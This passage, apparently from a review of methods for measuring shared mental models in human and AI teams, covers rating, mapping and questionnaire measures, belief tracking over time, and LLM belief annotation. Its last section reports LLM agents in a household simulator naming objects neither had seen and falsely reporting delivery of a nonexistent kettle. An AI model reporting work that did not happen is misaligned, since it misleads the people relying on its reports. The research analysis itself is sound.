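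If experts disagree, it helps to first calculate how closely they match one another. Experts who match one another no better than beginners do can't serve as a standard. If the disagreement comes from an ambiguous concept or a mistake, discussion will usually settle it. But sometimes experts have different methods that both work, and averaging their ratings would then produce a model that nobody holds. For example, if one expert rates a pair of concepts 7 and another rates it 1, the average of 4 describes neither method.

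In that case, it is better to keep both expert models and score each member against the closer one. Suppose Dana matches the first expert at 0.9 and the second at 0.3, and Lee does the reverse. Both score 0.9 for accuracy, but they are working to different plans, and only comparing Dana with Lee directly will show this. The researcher should fix the number of expert models in advance, because the best of five matches tends to be higher than the best of two by chance.

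Accuracy isn't always worth scoring. Bedwell left it out of her study, which simulated an emergency-room waiting area, because the teams had no single correct way to work.

### Do different measures agree?

Two measures of the same property should put teams in roughly the same order. Measures of shared mental models often fail to do so.

The most direct test is in *Evaluating shared mental model measures*. Ninety-six pairs of students learned a combat flight simulator, practised together, and then completed three measures covering the same eight concepts: a sequence map, pairwise ratings and a causal map. Pairwise ratings and causal maps were the most closely related, with a correlation of −0.26. The negative sign is expected because a low distance ratio means high sharedness, but the two scores shared only about 7% of their variance. Sequence maps were not significantly related to either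 of the other measures.

As a check, the study also paired every student with every other student except their real partner, since researchers can compare two people's answers even if they never flew together. The strongest correlation among these 18,240 pseudo-pairs was −0.16. Each student appears in 190 of the pairs, so they provide far less independent evidence than their number implies, but nothing in these results suggests that a larger sample would have revealed better agreement.

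The type of judgement seems to have mattered more than the formula. Scores computed from the same ratings with different formulas matched much better than scores computed from different ratings with the same formula. This is plausible because two people can agree about which steps belong together but disagree about their order. Noise may also have contributed to the mismatches, since the students were new to the game and always did the causal map last, when they were most tired. But fatigue can't easily explain why the first two measures didn't match each other.

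Resick and colleagues found a similar pattern in 56 teams, whose members worked through the same ten city decisions in three ways. They rated all 45 pairs for a Pathfinder network, ranked the decisions by priority, and rated the importance of each. The correlations between the resulting team scores were:

| Measures compared | Match among teammates | Match with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and priority rankings | 0.42 | −0.05 |
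| Networks and importance ratings | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Priority rankings and importance ratings | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The two measures that agreed best about sharedness did not agree at all about accuracy. Of the three measures, only the networks were related to how quickly teams adapted after a simulated earthquake and how well their cities did afterwards, mainly through how closely they matched the experts' networks. This favours networks for tasks of this kind, but, as with component weights, a measure chosen because it predicts performance needs to be tested on new teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus likewise found, across studies, that the correlation between shared mental models and team process depends on the measure used.

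The formula used to compare members' ratings can change the conclusion, even when the ratings are identical. Bedwell scored 60 teams of two or three people by both correlation and Euclidean distance. Since a high correlation and a low distance both indicate that members' beliefs match, the two scores should have a strong negative correlation. That correlation was −0.51 for beliefs about the task and −0.54 for beliefs about teammates' personalities, but only −0.18 for beliefs about how the team interacts.

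Bedwell compared pairs who had worked together throughout with pairs who had just lost a third member. The interaction models of pairs who had lost a member were significantly further apart when measured by distance (p = 0.004), but not when measured by correlation (p = 0.44). She ran many tests on small groups, so the effect of losing a member needs confirming, but anyone who had calculated only the correlation would have had no reason to look for it.

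Some choices of method make little difference. Lim and Klein, for instance, got very similar results from QAP correlations and Pathfinder's similarity index. In general, though, a sharedness of 0.4 in one study is comparable to a 0.4 in another only if both used the same kind of judgement and the same formula.

### Asking members whether they agree

It is much quicker to ask members whether they *think* they share an understanding. van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, built a general questionnaire for this purpose from more than 300 items in earlier research. All 20 statements begin with "Team members have a similar understanding about", and members answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four statements cover each of these topics:

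- equipment, such as the tools the team needs
- execution, such as how best to perform the tasks
- interaction, such as how to communicate
- composition, such as one another's abilities
- time, such as deadlines

The first four correspond to the models that Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse listed in 1993. Time was harder to add because, in the first sample, statements about timing clustered with those about execution. This happened because most of the timing statements concerned the order of tasks. The researchers rewrote the timing statements and tested the new version on other people.

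In a sample of 288 people, five factors fitted the answers much better than one, with a comparative fit index of 0.97 rather than 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But the factors overlap heavily. Under a test that the paper cites, the execution factor should correlate with each of the others at less than 0.72, but the correlations range from 0.74 to 0.84. A team that scores low on execution will probably score low on the other topics too, and a manager should not treat those low scores as five separate problems.

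To check whether the answers could describe teams as well as individuals, van Rensburg and colleagues surveyed 340 people in 100 working teams. Average rwg(j) was 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but the intraclass correlation ICC(1), the share of variation in answers that lies between teams, was only 0.27. The two figures are compatible because people in most teams gave fairly high answers and rwg(j) rises with the number of items. By its formula, a score of 0.98 on twenty items corresponds to only about 0.71 on a single item.

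A related measure, ICC(2), shows how reliably team averages distinguish one team from another. It was 0.62 for the whole scale but 0.32 for composition, and the paper cites a guideline that treats values below 0.40 as poor. Teams had 8.7 members on average, but only 3.4 per team answered, so the averages might be more reliable if more members responded.

The scale's main limit is that members can be wrong about how well they agree. Dana and Lee could both give a 7 to the statement about sharing information, despite their different ideas about when to report. Their perceived sharedness and rwg would then both be as high as possible. Three members who all answer 1 would also have the maximum rwg of 1, though they agree that they don't understand one another. The team's score is therefore the mean, and rwg only shows whether that mean fairly summarizes the members' views.

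The questionnaire is still useful for surveying many teams with different jobs, because it takes a few minutes and needs no task analysis. It could also identify teams that wrongly think they agree, if combined with a direct comparison of beliefs.

### Choosing a measure

The best starting point is the kind of mismatch that would harm the team:

| What the measurer wants to know | Elicitation | Score |
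|---|---|---|
| Do members connect the same concepts? | Pairwise ratings | Network overlap (C or S) |
| Do they expect the same order of steps? | Sequence map | Shared links |
| Do they expect the same causes and effects? | Causal map | Distance ratio |
| Do they group situations in the same way? | Card sort | Share of card pairs treated alike |
| Do they have the same priorities? | Ranking | Spearman correlation |
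| Do they agree on an amount or a level? | Direct estimate or rating | Euclidean distance or rwg |
| What do they think matters in the first place? | Free description | Overlap between coded concepts and links |
| Do they believe that they agree? | Five-factor scale | Team mean, with ICC and rwg as checks |

The preferred method may be impractical. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus point out that card sorts and pairwise ratings are least feasible in disaster response, military and medical settings, which are also where researchers expect shared mental models to matter most. In those settings, researchers can use the full method during training and ask a few direct questions on the job. Tracking beliefs during a task requires even quicker methods.

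If the budget allows two measures, they should involve different judgements, such as a sequence map and pairwise ratings. A second formula needs no new data, but the measurer should name the main formula before seeing the results. If the two measures barely correlate, they should not be averaged into one score, because the average would have no clear meaning.

The pseudo-pairs from the flight-simulator study also suggest a check that requires no more data. Researchers can calculate the same score for real teams and for people from different teams who do the same jobs. If strangers match at 0.50 and teammates at 0.52, the score mostly reflects what everyone in that line of work believes. Those common beliefs may well help people coordinate, but a score that is barely higher for teammates than for strangers is unlikely to explain why one team does better than another.

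## Following teammates' beliefs while a task runs

Questionnaires before and after the search would miss the rescuers' mismatch over room 4, because it began and ended in between. Suppose Dana finished searching the room at minute 6, and Lee searched it again from minute 8 to minute 9.5. Their beliefs about the room would have differed for three and a half minutes, and the mismatch would have ended only because Lee had searched the room himself.

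A low agreement score after a task is hard to interpret, since the members may have disagreed from the start or started disagreeing only in the last minute. Asking them afterwards when they stopped agreeing wouldn't help much, because Lee didn't notice it happening.

Researchers can repeat the questionnaire, pause the task to ask questions, or infer beliefs from what people say and do. Repeated questionnaires suit beliefs that change over weeks. Pausing gives direct answers during a task but interrupts it. Inference avoids the interruption but is less accurate. Researchers studying teams of software agents can largely avoid this choice, because a program can often read the agents' beliefs at every step.

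### Repeating the questionnaire

In *Tracking individual trajectories of perceived shared mental models*, Santos, Li and de Jong (2023) surveyed more than 300 people six times during their first 12 weeks in a new project team. Participants rated how well they thought the team shared an understanding of the five topics from the perceived-sharedness scale. The researchers then grouped participants by how their ratings changed. Some ratings stayed high or low throughout, some rose or fell and then levelled off, and others rose and later dropped. Starting and ending ratings also differed between topics.

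An average over the whole sample would hide these patterns. If half the people go from 3 to 5 and the other half from 5 to 3, the average stays at 4. But Santos and colleagues followed individuals rather than teams, so their results can't show whether any two teammates came to agree.

*How Dynamics in Perceptual Shared Cognition and Team Potency Predict Team Performance* (2020) followed 37 professional project teams over almost two years. Change in perceived sharedness benefited performance more than its initial level did. Team potency, a team's confidence that it can do well, mediated the link. A perceived common understanding of the task predicted the quality and timeliness of the work, while a perceived common understanding of deadlines and pacing predicted only timeliness.

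A single survey at the start would have missed the change, which was the more useful of the two predictors. It is less clear what changed, because members reported only how much they thought they agreed. They may feel they understand one another better because the project is going well.

*Evolving team cognition* (2015) tracked how similarly members of 32 emergency on-scene-command teams understood which actions to take. Early change in this shared understanding was associated with better actions and more goals achieved at the end. Teams whose members' understanding became more similar tended to do better than teams where similarity stayed stable, but not better than teams where it fell. Falling similarity may sometimes mean that members are dividing up the work sensibly, but three groups drawn from 32 teams are too small to settle this.

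It also helps to track each component of a shared mental model separately. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* measured 29 trauma-room teams before and after training. Among teams that trained with a checklist, similarity of beliefs about who was responsible for which task rose from 61% to 74%, while similarity of beliefs about communication rose only from 81% to 83%. The total score, which rose from 71% to 78%, doesn't show this difference. Two measurements are also too few to show when the scores rose or how long the gain lasted.

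Repeating a questionnaire can also change what it measures. A team that answers questions about its deadlines every two weeks may start to discuss those deadlines.

### Pausing to ask

A survey every two weeks is too infrequent to track beliefs during a twelve-minute search. Pausing the search to ask both rescuers about the same facts at the same moment makes their answers easy to compare, but the questions can prompt a radio call.

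In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) asked people about their intentions in a less disruptive way. Forty people each worked with a robot teammate on two simulated tasks, moving heavy boxes to a truck and rescuing flood victims. Participants clicked on their intended destination whenever it changed, and a prompt appeared if five time steps passed without a report. After each trial, they watched a replay showing their actions and reported destinations, and corrected any mistakes.

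This produces an almost continuous record of one intention with very little effort. But the software let participants pick up a box, drop it or rescue someone only at the destination they had reported. That kept reports consistent with actions, but people may plan more carefully when they must declare a destination before acting. With the replay, people who know how a trial ended may misremember what they intended halfway through.

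A researcher can reduce these effects by asking about several rooms at unpredictable times and by keeping teammates from hearing each other's answers. Running some teams without pauses also gives a useful comparison. If the paused teams search fewer rooms twice, the questions have probably changed their behaviour.

### Inferring beliefs from talk

Teams that work by radio or telephone already produce a record of their beliefs. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used such a record to count discrepancies in twenty pairs playing a video game. The two players shared a tower. The spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the photographer had powerful binoculars but relied on the spotter to describe the targets. Each pair played four eight-minute levels, themed around local law enforcement, mountain rescue, beach patrol and poaching. Fog or white noise disrupted each level,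 on average 325 seconds after the start.

A language model transcribed the conversations, and people checked the transcripts. Another language model then updated each player's beliefs, goals and commitments after every contribution to the dialogue, and looked for four types of discrepancy. The examples are the paper's own illustrations, not incidents from the game:

| Type | Definition | Example |
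|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | One member believes something and another believes the opposite | The leader thinks a wing of the building will collapse in 30 minutes, but the safety officer thinks it will be stable for two hours |
| Omission | A member's model lacks something that a teammate believes | A hazardous-materials specialist knows where the team needs special gear, but the leader doesn't |
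| Unsupported belief | Nothing confirms or contradicts a member's belief | A searcher thinks there was tapping to the northwest, but no teammate or beacon confirms it |
| False belief | A member's belief conflicts with an established fact | A navigator thinks the missing hikers are three miles north, but they are three miles south |

A team with many omissions may need a routine for reporting, while a team with many contradictions may need to discuss how its members interpret the situation. To detect false beliefs, researchers need a reliable record of the facts.

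Some mismatches fit more than one definition. Lee's belief that nobody has searched room 4 contradicts Dana's and is also false, so anyone counting discrepancies needs a rule for whether to count it once or twice.

The model detected 1,447 discrepancies, a little over two per minute of play. Each team had between 44 and 176. Omissions were by far the most common type, and false and unsupported beliefs were rare.

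The large number of omissions is hard to interpret because the game, by design, gave the players different information. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz inferred an omission by comparing what a player's role implied they should know with what their talk revealed. If the photographer doesn't need a detail from the spotter's instructions, not knowing it may just reflect a sensible division of knowledge. A player may also know something without mentioning it.

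The paper then tested whether a team's discrepancy counts on the first three levels could predict its count on level 4. It used the average of the three counts as the prediction, so a team with 20, 26 and 23 discrepancies would have a predicted count of 23. Across the twenty teams, predicted and actual counts correlated at 0.56 (p = 0.01).

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that stable differences between teams could produce this correlation. If one team always has about 15 discrepancies per level and another always has about 40, each team's past average will predict its future counts well, even if it doesn't predict when the team's coordination will break down. The difference could come from how much the teams talk, because a longer conversation gives the model more statements to compare.

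Predicting when a team will depart from its own average would be harder and more useful. One pair, team 6, had many discrepancies on the first two levels, far fewer on level 3, and many again on level 4. Its average gave a reasonable prediction for level 4, but the same method would have missed the improvement on level 3.

The paper checks its discrepancy counts against performance by comparing only two teams. Team 8 scored 8 points out of 19 for identifying targets, while team 16, which had more discrepancies, scored 5. The paper calls this a strong correlation and empirical validation, but the team with fewer discrepancies would score higher about half the time even if discrepancies had nothing to do with performance. The two measures also overlap, because teams earned points only for things they explicitly confirmed seeing. A player who saw a target and kept quiet could both lose points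 and add an omission to the discrepancy count.

### How accurately do language models annotate beliefs?

All these counts depend on how well a language model can work out people's beliefs from what they say. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested this on recordings of an earlier search task. A remote director with an incomplete map guided a searcher by audio link as they explored a floor of a building. Six of the dialogues, totaling 1,142 utterances, came with video from a camera on the searcher's head.

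Two students annotated the searcher's and director's beliefs, goals and commitments from the dialogue alone, then resolved their disagreements. They repeated this with the video, and these second annotations served as the ground truth. Three language models, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 8.5B, annotated the transcripts without video. Another step used a language model to compare each set of annotations with the ground truth.

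The study uses the same four names for discrepancies, but here they mostly describe an annotator's mistakes. An omission, for example, is a belief that the annotator failed to record. Adding up the published counts for each type gives these totals:

| Annotator | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 |
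| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 |
| People without video | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 |

The 2026 version of *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* has the same counts. Claude had almost three discrepancies per utterance, mostly because it added beliefs the video didn't support. o3-mini had fewer, many of them omissions. Gemma omitted almost nothing, and most of its discrepancies were contradictions. People added far fewer unsupported beliefs than any of the models, but they too had many contradictions and omissions. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from working without video, and a model could annotate dialogue as well as a person and still make many errors.

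The models' mistakes clustered around references to space, such as which room the searcher was in, and around hesitations and false starts in the transcript. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also suggest that unsupported beliefs accumulate over long dialogues, but their counts don't consistently support this. Claude and o3-mini produced the most unsupported beliefs per utterance in dialogue 4, the second shortest.

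The judges made mistakes as well. The researchers checked every reported discrepancy in one dialogue by hand. When each model judged its own annotations, o3-mini was right 88% of the time, Gemma 79% and Claude 73%. When Claude judged the human annotations, only 98 of its 187 reported discrepancies were real. The human total may therefore be heavily inflated, which makes the comparison between people and models unreliable. The check covered only the discrepancies the judges reported, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

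Counting contradictions as errors would also be a problem. The study defines them as opposing beliefs held by the searcher and the director, but the two may really disagree. An annotator who correctly recorded that disagreement would be penalised for identifying the kind of mismatch a study of teams is meant to find.

Newer models have overtaken all three, so their error rates are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Anyone using a model to annotate a team's talk should check a sample by hand, ideally against a video or a log of events, and include passages where the model reported no discrepancy.

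### Inferring beliefs from actions

People often reveal what they believe without saying anything. When Lee walks towards room 4, he probably thinks that nobody has searched it. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, turned this kind of reasoning into a method for detecting mismatches in surgical teams. For each member, it calculates:

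P(belief given actions) ∝ P(belief) × Π P(action given situation and belief)

The first term on the right is how likely the belief was before the member acted. The method multiplies this by the probability of each observed action for a member with that belief, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all possible beliefs add up to 1. It picks the most likely belief for each member and reports a mismatch if these beliefs differ.

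In one of the paper's simulations, a scrub nurse asks a circulating nurse to fetch either sutures from a cabinet or a scalpel from a storage area. The program detects the request but not which item was requested. Suppose a nurse fetching sutures steps towards the cabinet with probability 0.8, and a nurse fetching a scalpel does so with probability 0.3. If both errands were equally likely at first, then after two steps towards the cabinet the weight for sutures is 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 and the weight for a scalpel is 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045. The probability that the circulating nurse is fetching sutures is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.045) = 0.88.

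Now suppose a scalpel has just fallen on the floor, which makes it 70% likely that the scrub nurse asked for a new one. The program reports a mismatch because the most likely beliefs differ. But the probability of a mismatch is only 0.88 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.65, and reporting that figure would be more informative than reporting the mismatch alone.

The calculation treats the nurses' beliefs as independent before anyone acts, so with two equally likely items it starts from a 50% chance of a mismatch. That seems far too high for nurses who have just spoken to each other.

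In tests on simulated runs, the method detected 75.9% of mismatches when given seven steps around the request, and 98.5% when given full runs of about 30 steps. These figures measure recall, the share of real mismatches found, so they don't show how many false alarms the method raised.

The other simulation allows a fuller calculation. After heart surgery, an anaesthetist gives protamine to reverse the effect of a blood thinner. The surgeon expects a gradual dose, but a trainee may wrongly think the whole dose should go in at once, which can be dangerous. The program has to detect this misunderstanding before the surgeon asks for the drug. It relies mainly on how much the trainee communicates, because the simulation makes trainees who understand the procedure communicate more.

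Of 300 simulated teams, 155 had a mismatch, and the program detected 119 of them (76.8%). It was correct for 199 teams overall (66.3%), so it must have correctly classified 80 of the 145 teams without a mismatch and raised false alarms for the other 65.

Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less than missed errors when lives are at risk, but mismatches were unusually common in this simulation. If only 5% of trainees were mistaken and the program's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, then in 1,000 operations it would detect about 38 of the 50 mismatches and raise about 426 false alarms. With that many false alarms, a surgical team would soon learn to ignore the program. Setting the program to assume that mistakes are rare would reduce the false alarms but cause it to miss more of the real mismatches.

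The test also favoured the method because the program used the same behavioural rules that had generated the data. The rules that real trainees follow aren't known, so the later *Socratic* system learned its rules from the 40 people who had reported their destinations. When it detected a mismatch that seemed likely to do more harm than an interruption, it paused the task and suggested a plan.

In a randomised trial with 30 people in each group, those who received this coaching did better on both tasks. On the flood task, their teams rescued an average of 6.1 of 7 victims, compared with 5.3 without coaching. This shows that the system was useful, but not how often it inferred beliefs correctly. It recommended the plan it calculated to be best, and good advice can help even when the mismatch it inferred does not exist.

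Accuracy is easier to measure when researchers create the false belief themselves. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, did this with teams of three on a 15-minute rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. Players could leave numbered markers near rooms. For two players, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's instructions swapped these meanings, and nobody told the players that their instructions might differ.

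The researchers' program had to work out which player had the swapped instructions. Every second, it checked which victims were on each player's screen and which markers the player had placed. If someone placed marker 2 soon after seeing a victim, the program raised its estimate of the probability that this player had the majority's instructions. It also estimated which meanings the team had adopted, because a player may go along with the others despite having different instructions.

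In cross-validation on 52 missions, where the program made predictions for missions it had not trained on, its accuracy was 0.65, with a spread of ±0.17. Guessing would give 0.33. On 12 further missions, the program scored 0.41 and human observers scored 0.33, which is no better than chance. The paper calls the program's performance comparable to theirs. These scores correspond to five and four correct answers. Someone guessing at random would get at least five right about 37% of the time, so the evidence that the method works comes mainly from the 52 missions.

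The mistakes mostly came from missions in which players hardly used the markers or invented their own uses for them. One player put marker 2 on rooms with rubble to clear, and the program counted this as evidence of the swapped instructions because no victims were nearby. The program also treated every victim on a player's screen as seen, and it did not use what players said to one another.

Soares and colleagues plot the program's estimates over time. Each player's instructions stayed the same throughout the mission, so a jump in the estimates at 200 seconds means that the program had received new evidence, not that anyone had changed their mind.

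Some researchers use physical signals instead. *Comparative Evaluation of Multivariate Coordination Methods to Assess Team Cognition* describes growing interest in measures such as skin conductance and movement, which can show whether teammates' responses rise and fall together. These signals can be recorded continuously, but they don't measure what anyone believes, so Dana and Lee could have synchronised pulses while disagreeing about room 4.

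### Reporting a time series

The sampling interval determines which mismatches a study can find. A researcher who questions the rescuers at 0, 5 and 10 minutes will miss the mismatch between 6:00 and 9:30. If a mismatch is shorter than the interval and is equally likely to begin at any time, the chance of catching it is its duration divided by the interval. For a 3.5-minute mismatch and a 5-minute interval, that is 70%.

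Sampling also makes the duration of the mismatch uncertain. If the researcher asks every two minutes starting at 1:00, the mismatch appears at 7:00 and 9:00 but not at 5:00 or 11:00. It could therefore have lasted anywhere between two and six minutes. A report should give this range, because "four minutes" would imply more precision than the data allow.

There is no standard interval between measurements, even for slow changes. A planned study of 400 people, listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, was partly meant to find the best timing and spacing. For a short task, a sensible starting point is how quickly a mismatch can do harm. If Lee can begin a wasted search two minutes after his belief becomes false, the researcher needs to sample more often than every two minutes.

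Lag is the delay between one event and a later one, and a report should name both events. Lee entered room 4 two minutes after the mismatch began, so a method that takes three minutes to detect it would be accurate but too late to save him the trip. When researchers relate sharedness to later performance, they should choose the lag in advance. If they try ten lags and report only the one with the strongest relationship, that relationship may be due to chance.

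Recovery time is how long it takes for beliefs to match again after a mismatch begins. For the rescuers, it was three and a half minutes. Leaving out mismatches that are still unresolved when the task ends makes a team look better than it is. Suppose a team resolves three mismatches after one, two and three minutes, and a fourth is still open after eight. The average of the resolved ones is two minutes, but the median of all four is 2.5 minutes, no matter how long the fourth would have lasted. The report should also record how each mismatch ended, because a radio message takes a team much less time and effort than a second search of the same room.

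Finally, each team needs its own baseline. Suppose one team's discrepancies per level rise from its usual 40 or so to 44, while another's rise from about 12 to 24. The first team still has more, but something has probably changed in the second. A rise is more surprising when the team's count normally varies little. A count of 24 stands out more after counts of 11, 12 and 13 than after 4, 12 and 20, though both sets average 12.

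If the amount of talk varies, discrepancies per 100 utterances are easier to compare than raw counts. The annotator also has to stay the same throughout a study, because the three language models differed so much on the same six dialogues that switching models halfway through could look like a change in the team.

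## Measuring belief alignment between language-model agents

A program can look up a BW4T agent's beliefs because the agent's designer gave it somewhere to store them. A language-model agent can work without such a store. At each step, a program sends a language model a prompt containing the agent's instructions, observations and past actions, then carries out the action the model writes back. Anyone comparing the beliefs of two such agents must therefore first decide what to treat as their beliefs.

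### What counts as a language model's belief

The easiest measure to collect is the belief set, a log of everything the agent has observed or been told. Keeping the log doesn't disturb the agent, but it records only what the agent had the chance to learn. If a robot receives a message that the cup is in the kitchen, its belief set includes that location even if the robot then searches the bedroom for the cup.

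Researchers can also ask agents what they believe. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural definition from Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. Asking is less disruptive with models than with people, because the question can be kept out of the main dialogue. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) copies the dialogue so far into a separate context and asks the question there.

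Using the separate copy is worthwhile because making an agent state its beliefs during a task can change what it does. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated household agents predict their partner's next action before choosing their own, and success fell in 15 of 16 comparisons. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had agents write their beliefs about the situation and their teammates while supplying a simulated city. The weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly and coordinated worse as a result.

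The wording of a question can affect the answer too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) therefore gives a model many different prompts about each case, infers one underlying belief from the answers, and tests whether that belief predicts what the model does in new situations.

That last test matters because an agent's actions can contradict its answers. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The prompt showed the whole grid, so the model had all the information it needed. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, but tried to go that way anyway.

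Three selected examples can't show how often this happens, but a larger test gave similar results. The researchers interrupted the model's written reasoning at many points, forced it to pick a move, and separately asked it six questions about the current state. Its preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes (2.1%). The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

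Okcu and colleagues also trained classifiers, known as probes, to read the agent's state from the numbers the model computes internally. The probes found the agent's exact position in states they had not trained on 34.8% of the time before the model reasoned and 13.1% afterwards, but the model's moves became more consistent with the beliefs the probes decoded. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

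In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use is probably the most essential for measuring a team, because two agents can match perfectly on a representation that has no influence on their actions and still interfere with each other.

Actions alone can't establish what an agent believes either, because they also depend on its goals. The robot in the bedroom may have forgotten the message about the cup, or it may be looking for a book. It helps to record two of these indirect measures of belief and inspect the cases where they conflict. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) does this for a game in which players try to identify hidden werewolves. The system logs an explicit belief beside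 each action. The two often failed to match, but the log lets researchers find and examine mismatches, such as a vote against someone other than the agent's top suspect.

An agent's confidence that teammates understand one another is a poor substitute for any of these measures because it captures only perceived sharedness, as do questionnaires that ask people whether they agree. *CollabSim* (2026) asked agents to report this confidence at every turn, and on a map task it stayed above 0.90 throughout.

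### Two agents in one house

In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) based their measures on logs. They used PARTNR, a benchmark of household tasks for two simulated agents, here a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour from or switch on objects. The agents start in different rooms, and the simulator carries out their chosen actions without error, so failures come from planning and coordination.

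Each agent has its own world graph, a tree that runs from the house to its rooms, furniture and objects. A program adds to the graph as the agent explores. Neither agent can read the other's graph, so an agent that needs an object from an unexplored room has to search for it or hear about it from the other agent.

The study compared three communication set-ups:

- Silent: the agents cannot send messages.
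- Costed messages: an agent that sends a message gives up its action for that turn. The paper calls this synchronous-costed.
- Free messages: an agent can attach a message to any action. The paper calls this asynchronous-cost-free.

The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with extra runs in which the prompt encouraged more messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large served as checks.

### The five measures, worked through

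The measures start from two sets for each agent. The observation set V contains every room, piece of furniture and object that the agent has seen. The belief set B contains all of V plus everything named in the messages the agent has received.

Observation convergence is the overlap between what the two agents have seen, |V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|. Belief convergence is the same fraction for their beliefs, B₀ and B₁. The alignment gap is belief convergence minus observation convergence, and is meant to isolate what dialogue adds. The gap is always 0 for silent teams.

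The other two measures describe the messages. Information novelty is the share of things named in a message that the sender has seen but the receiver hasn't. Belief-sensitive messaging compares that share with the share expected if the sender chose at random from the things it has seen. It is positive if senders favour things that are new to the receiver.

Suppose agent 0 has seen a, b, c and d, and agent 1 has seen c, d and e. Agent 0 sends one message. The table shows the scores if the message names only a and b, and if it also names x, which doesn't exist.

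| Measure | Names a and b | Names a, b and x |
|---|---|---|
| Observation convergence | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Belief convergence | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Alignment gap | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Information novelty | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Belief-sensitive messaging | 1.00 − 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17 |

The invented object x lowers belief convergence because it enters the receiver's belief set but not the sender's. This is odd, since the sender, agent 0, has just asserted that x exists. If agent 1 replies and names x, both sets contain it, and belief convergence rises to 5/6, or 0.83. Perversely, two agents that share a belief in a non-existent object therefore score higher than if neither had mentioned it.

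Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also calculate a "grounded" alignment gap that leaves out anything neither agent had seen. This removes x, but the gap can no longer be negative, so only its size is informative. If agents name only things that at least one of them has seen, a message can enlarge the overlap between their belief sets but can't add anything to the union.

### Results with and without dialogue

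The conflict rate in the next table is how often both agents chose the same action on the same target, as a share of the times both were choosing an action. All figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Set-up | Success rate | Conflict rate | Messages per task | Observation convergence | Belief convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.706 | 0.941 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Costed | 0.529 | 0.015 | 3.76 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
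| Costed, encouraged | 0.471 | 0.000 | 4.18 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Free | 0.412 | 0.224 | 13.35 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.392 | 0.014 | 19.15 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

When sending a message used up a turn, messaging cut conflict by 93 percentage points for Sonnet, 60 for Haiku and 41 for Mistral Large. But all three models completed fewer tasks than they did without messaging, by 18, 37 and 5 points. Letting agents send messages without losing a turn did not help, so lost turns can't be the main reason for the drop.

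Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the content of the messages. With costed messages, agents named 511 things by their identifiers in the simulator. Both agents had seen 110 of them, only the sender had seen 59, only the receiver had seen 5, and neither had seen the other 337 (66%). With free messages, neither agent had seen 65% of the things named. These references filled the receivers' belief sets with things the senders had never seen, which made the alignment gap negative in every set-up with dialogue. They suggest that models trained mostly on text-only conversation produce fluent plans about objects no agent has found.

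One task with free messages failed in this way. The agents had to take a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then move everything to a chair. In its first message, agent 0 reported that the kettle was already in the entryway. Agent 1 had just failed to find a kettle, but it confirmed in its next message that this step was complete. The agents later agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack, and finally reported delivering a kettle that never existed in the simulation. They completed none of the task, compared with 83% for the silent team.

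Messages could also help. In another task, agents with costed messages had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to a shelf. Agent 0 reported where it had placed the pineapple and told its partner where to put the food. The team completed the whole task, while the silent team completed a third of it. Yet the log listed two of the four things named in that message as seen by neither agent. The "neither" category therefore seems to mix invented objects with real ones that an agent expected to find, or that the latest snapshot of its world graph had not yet recorded.

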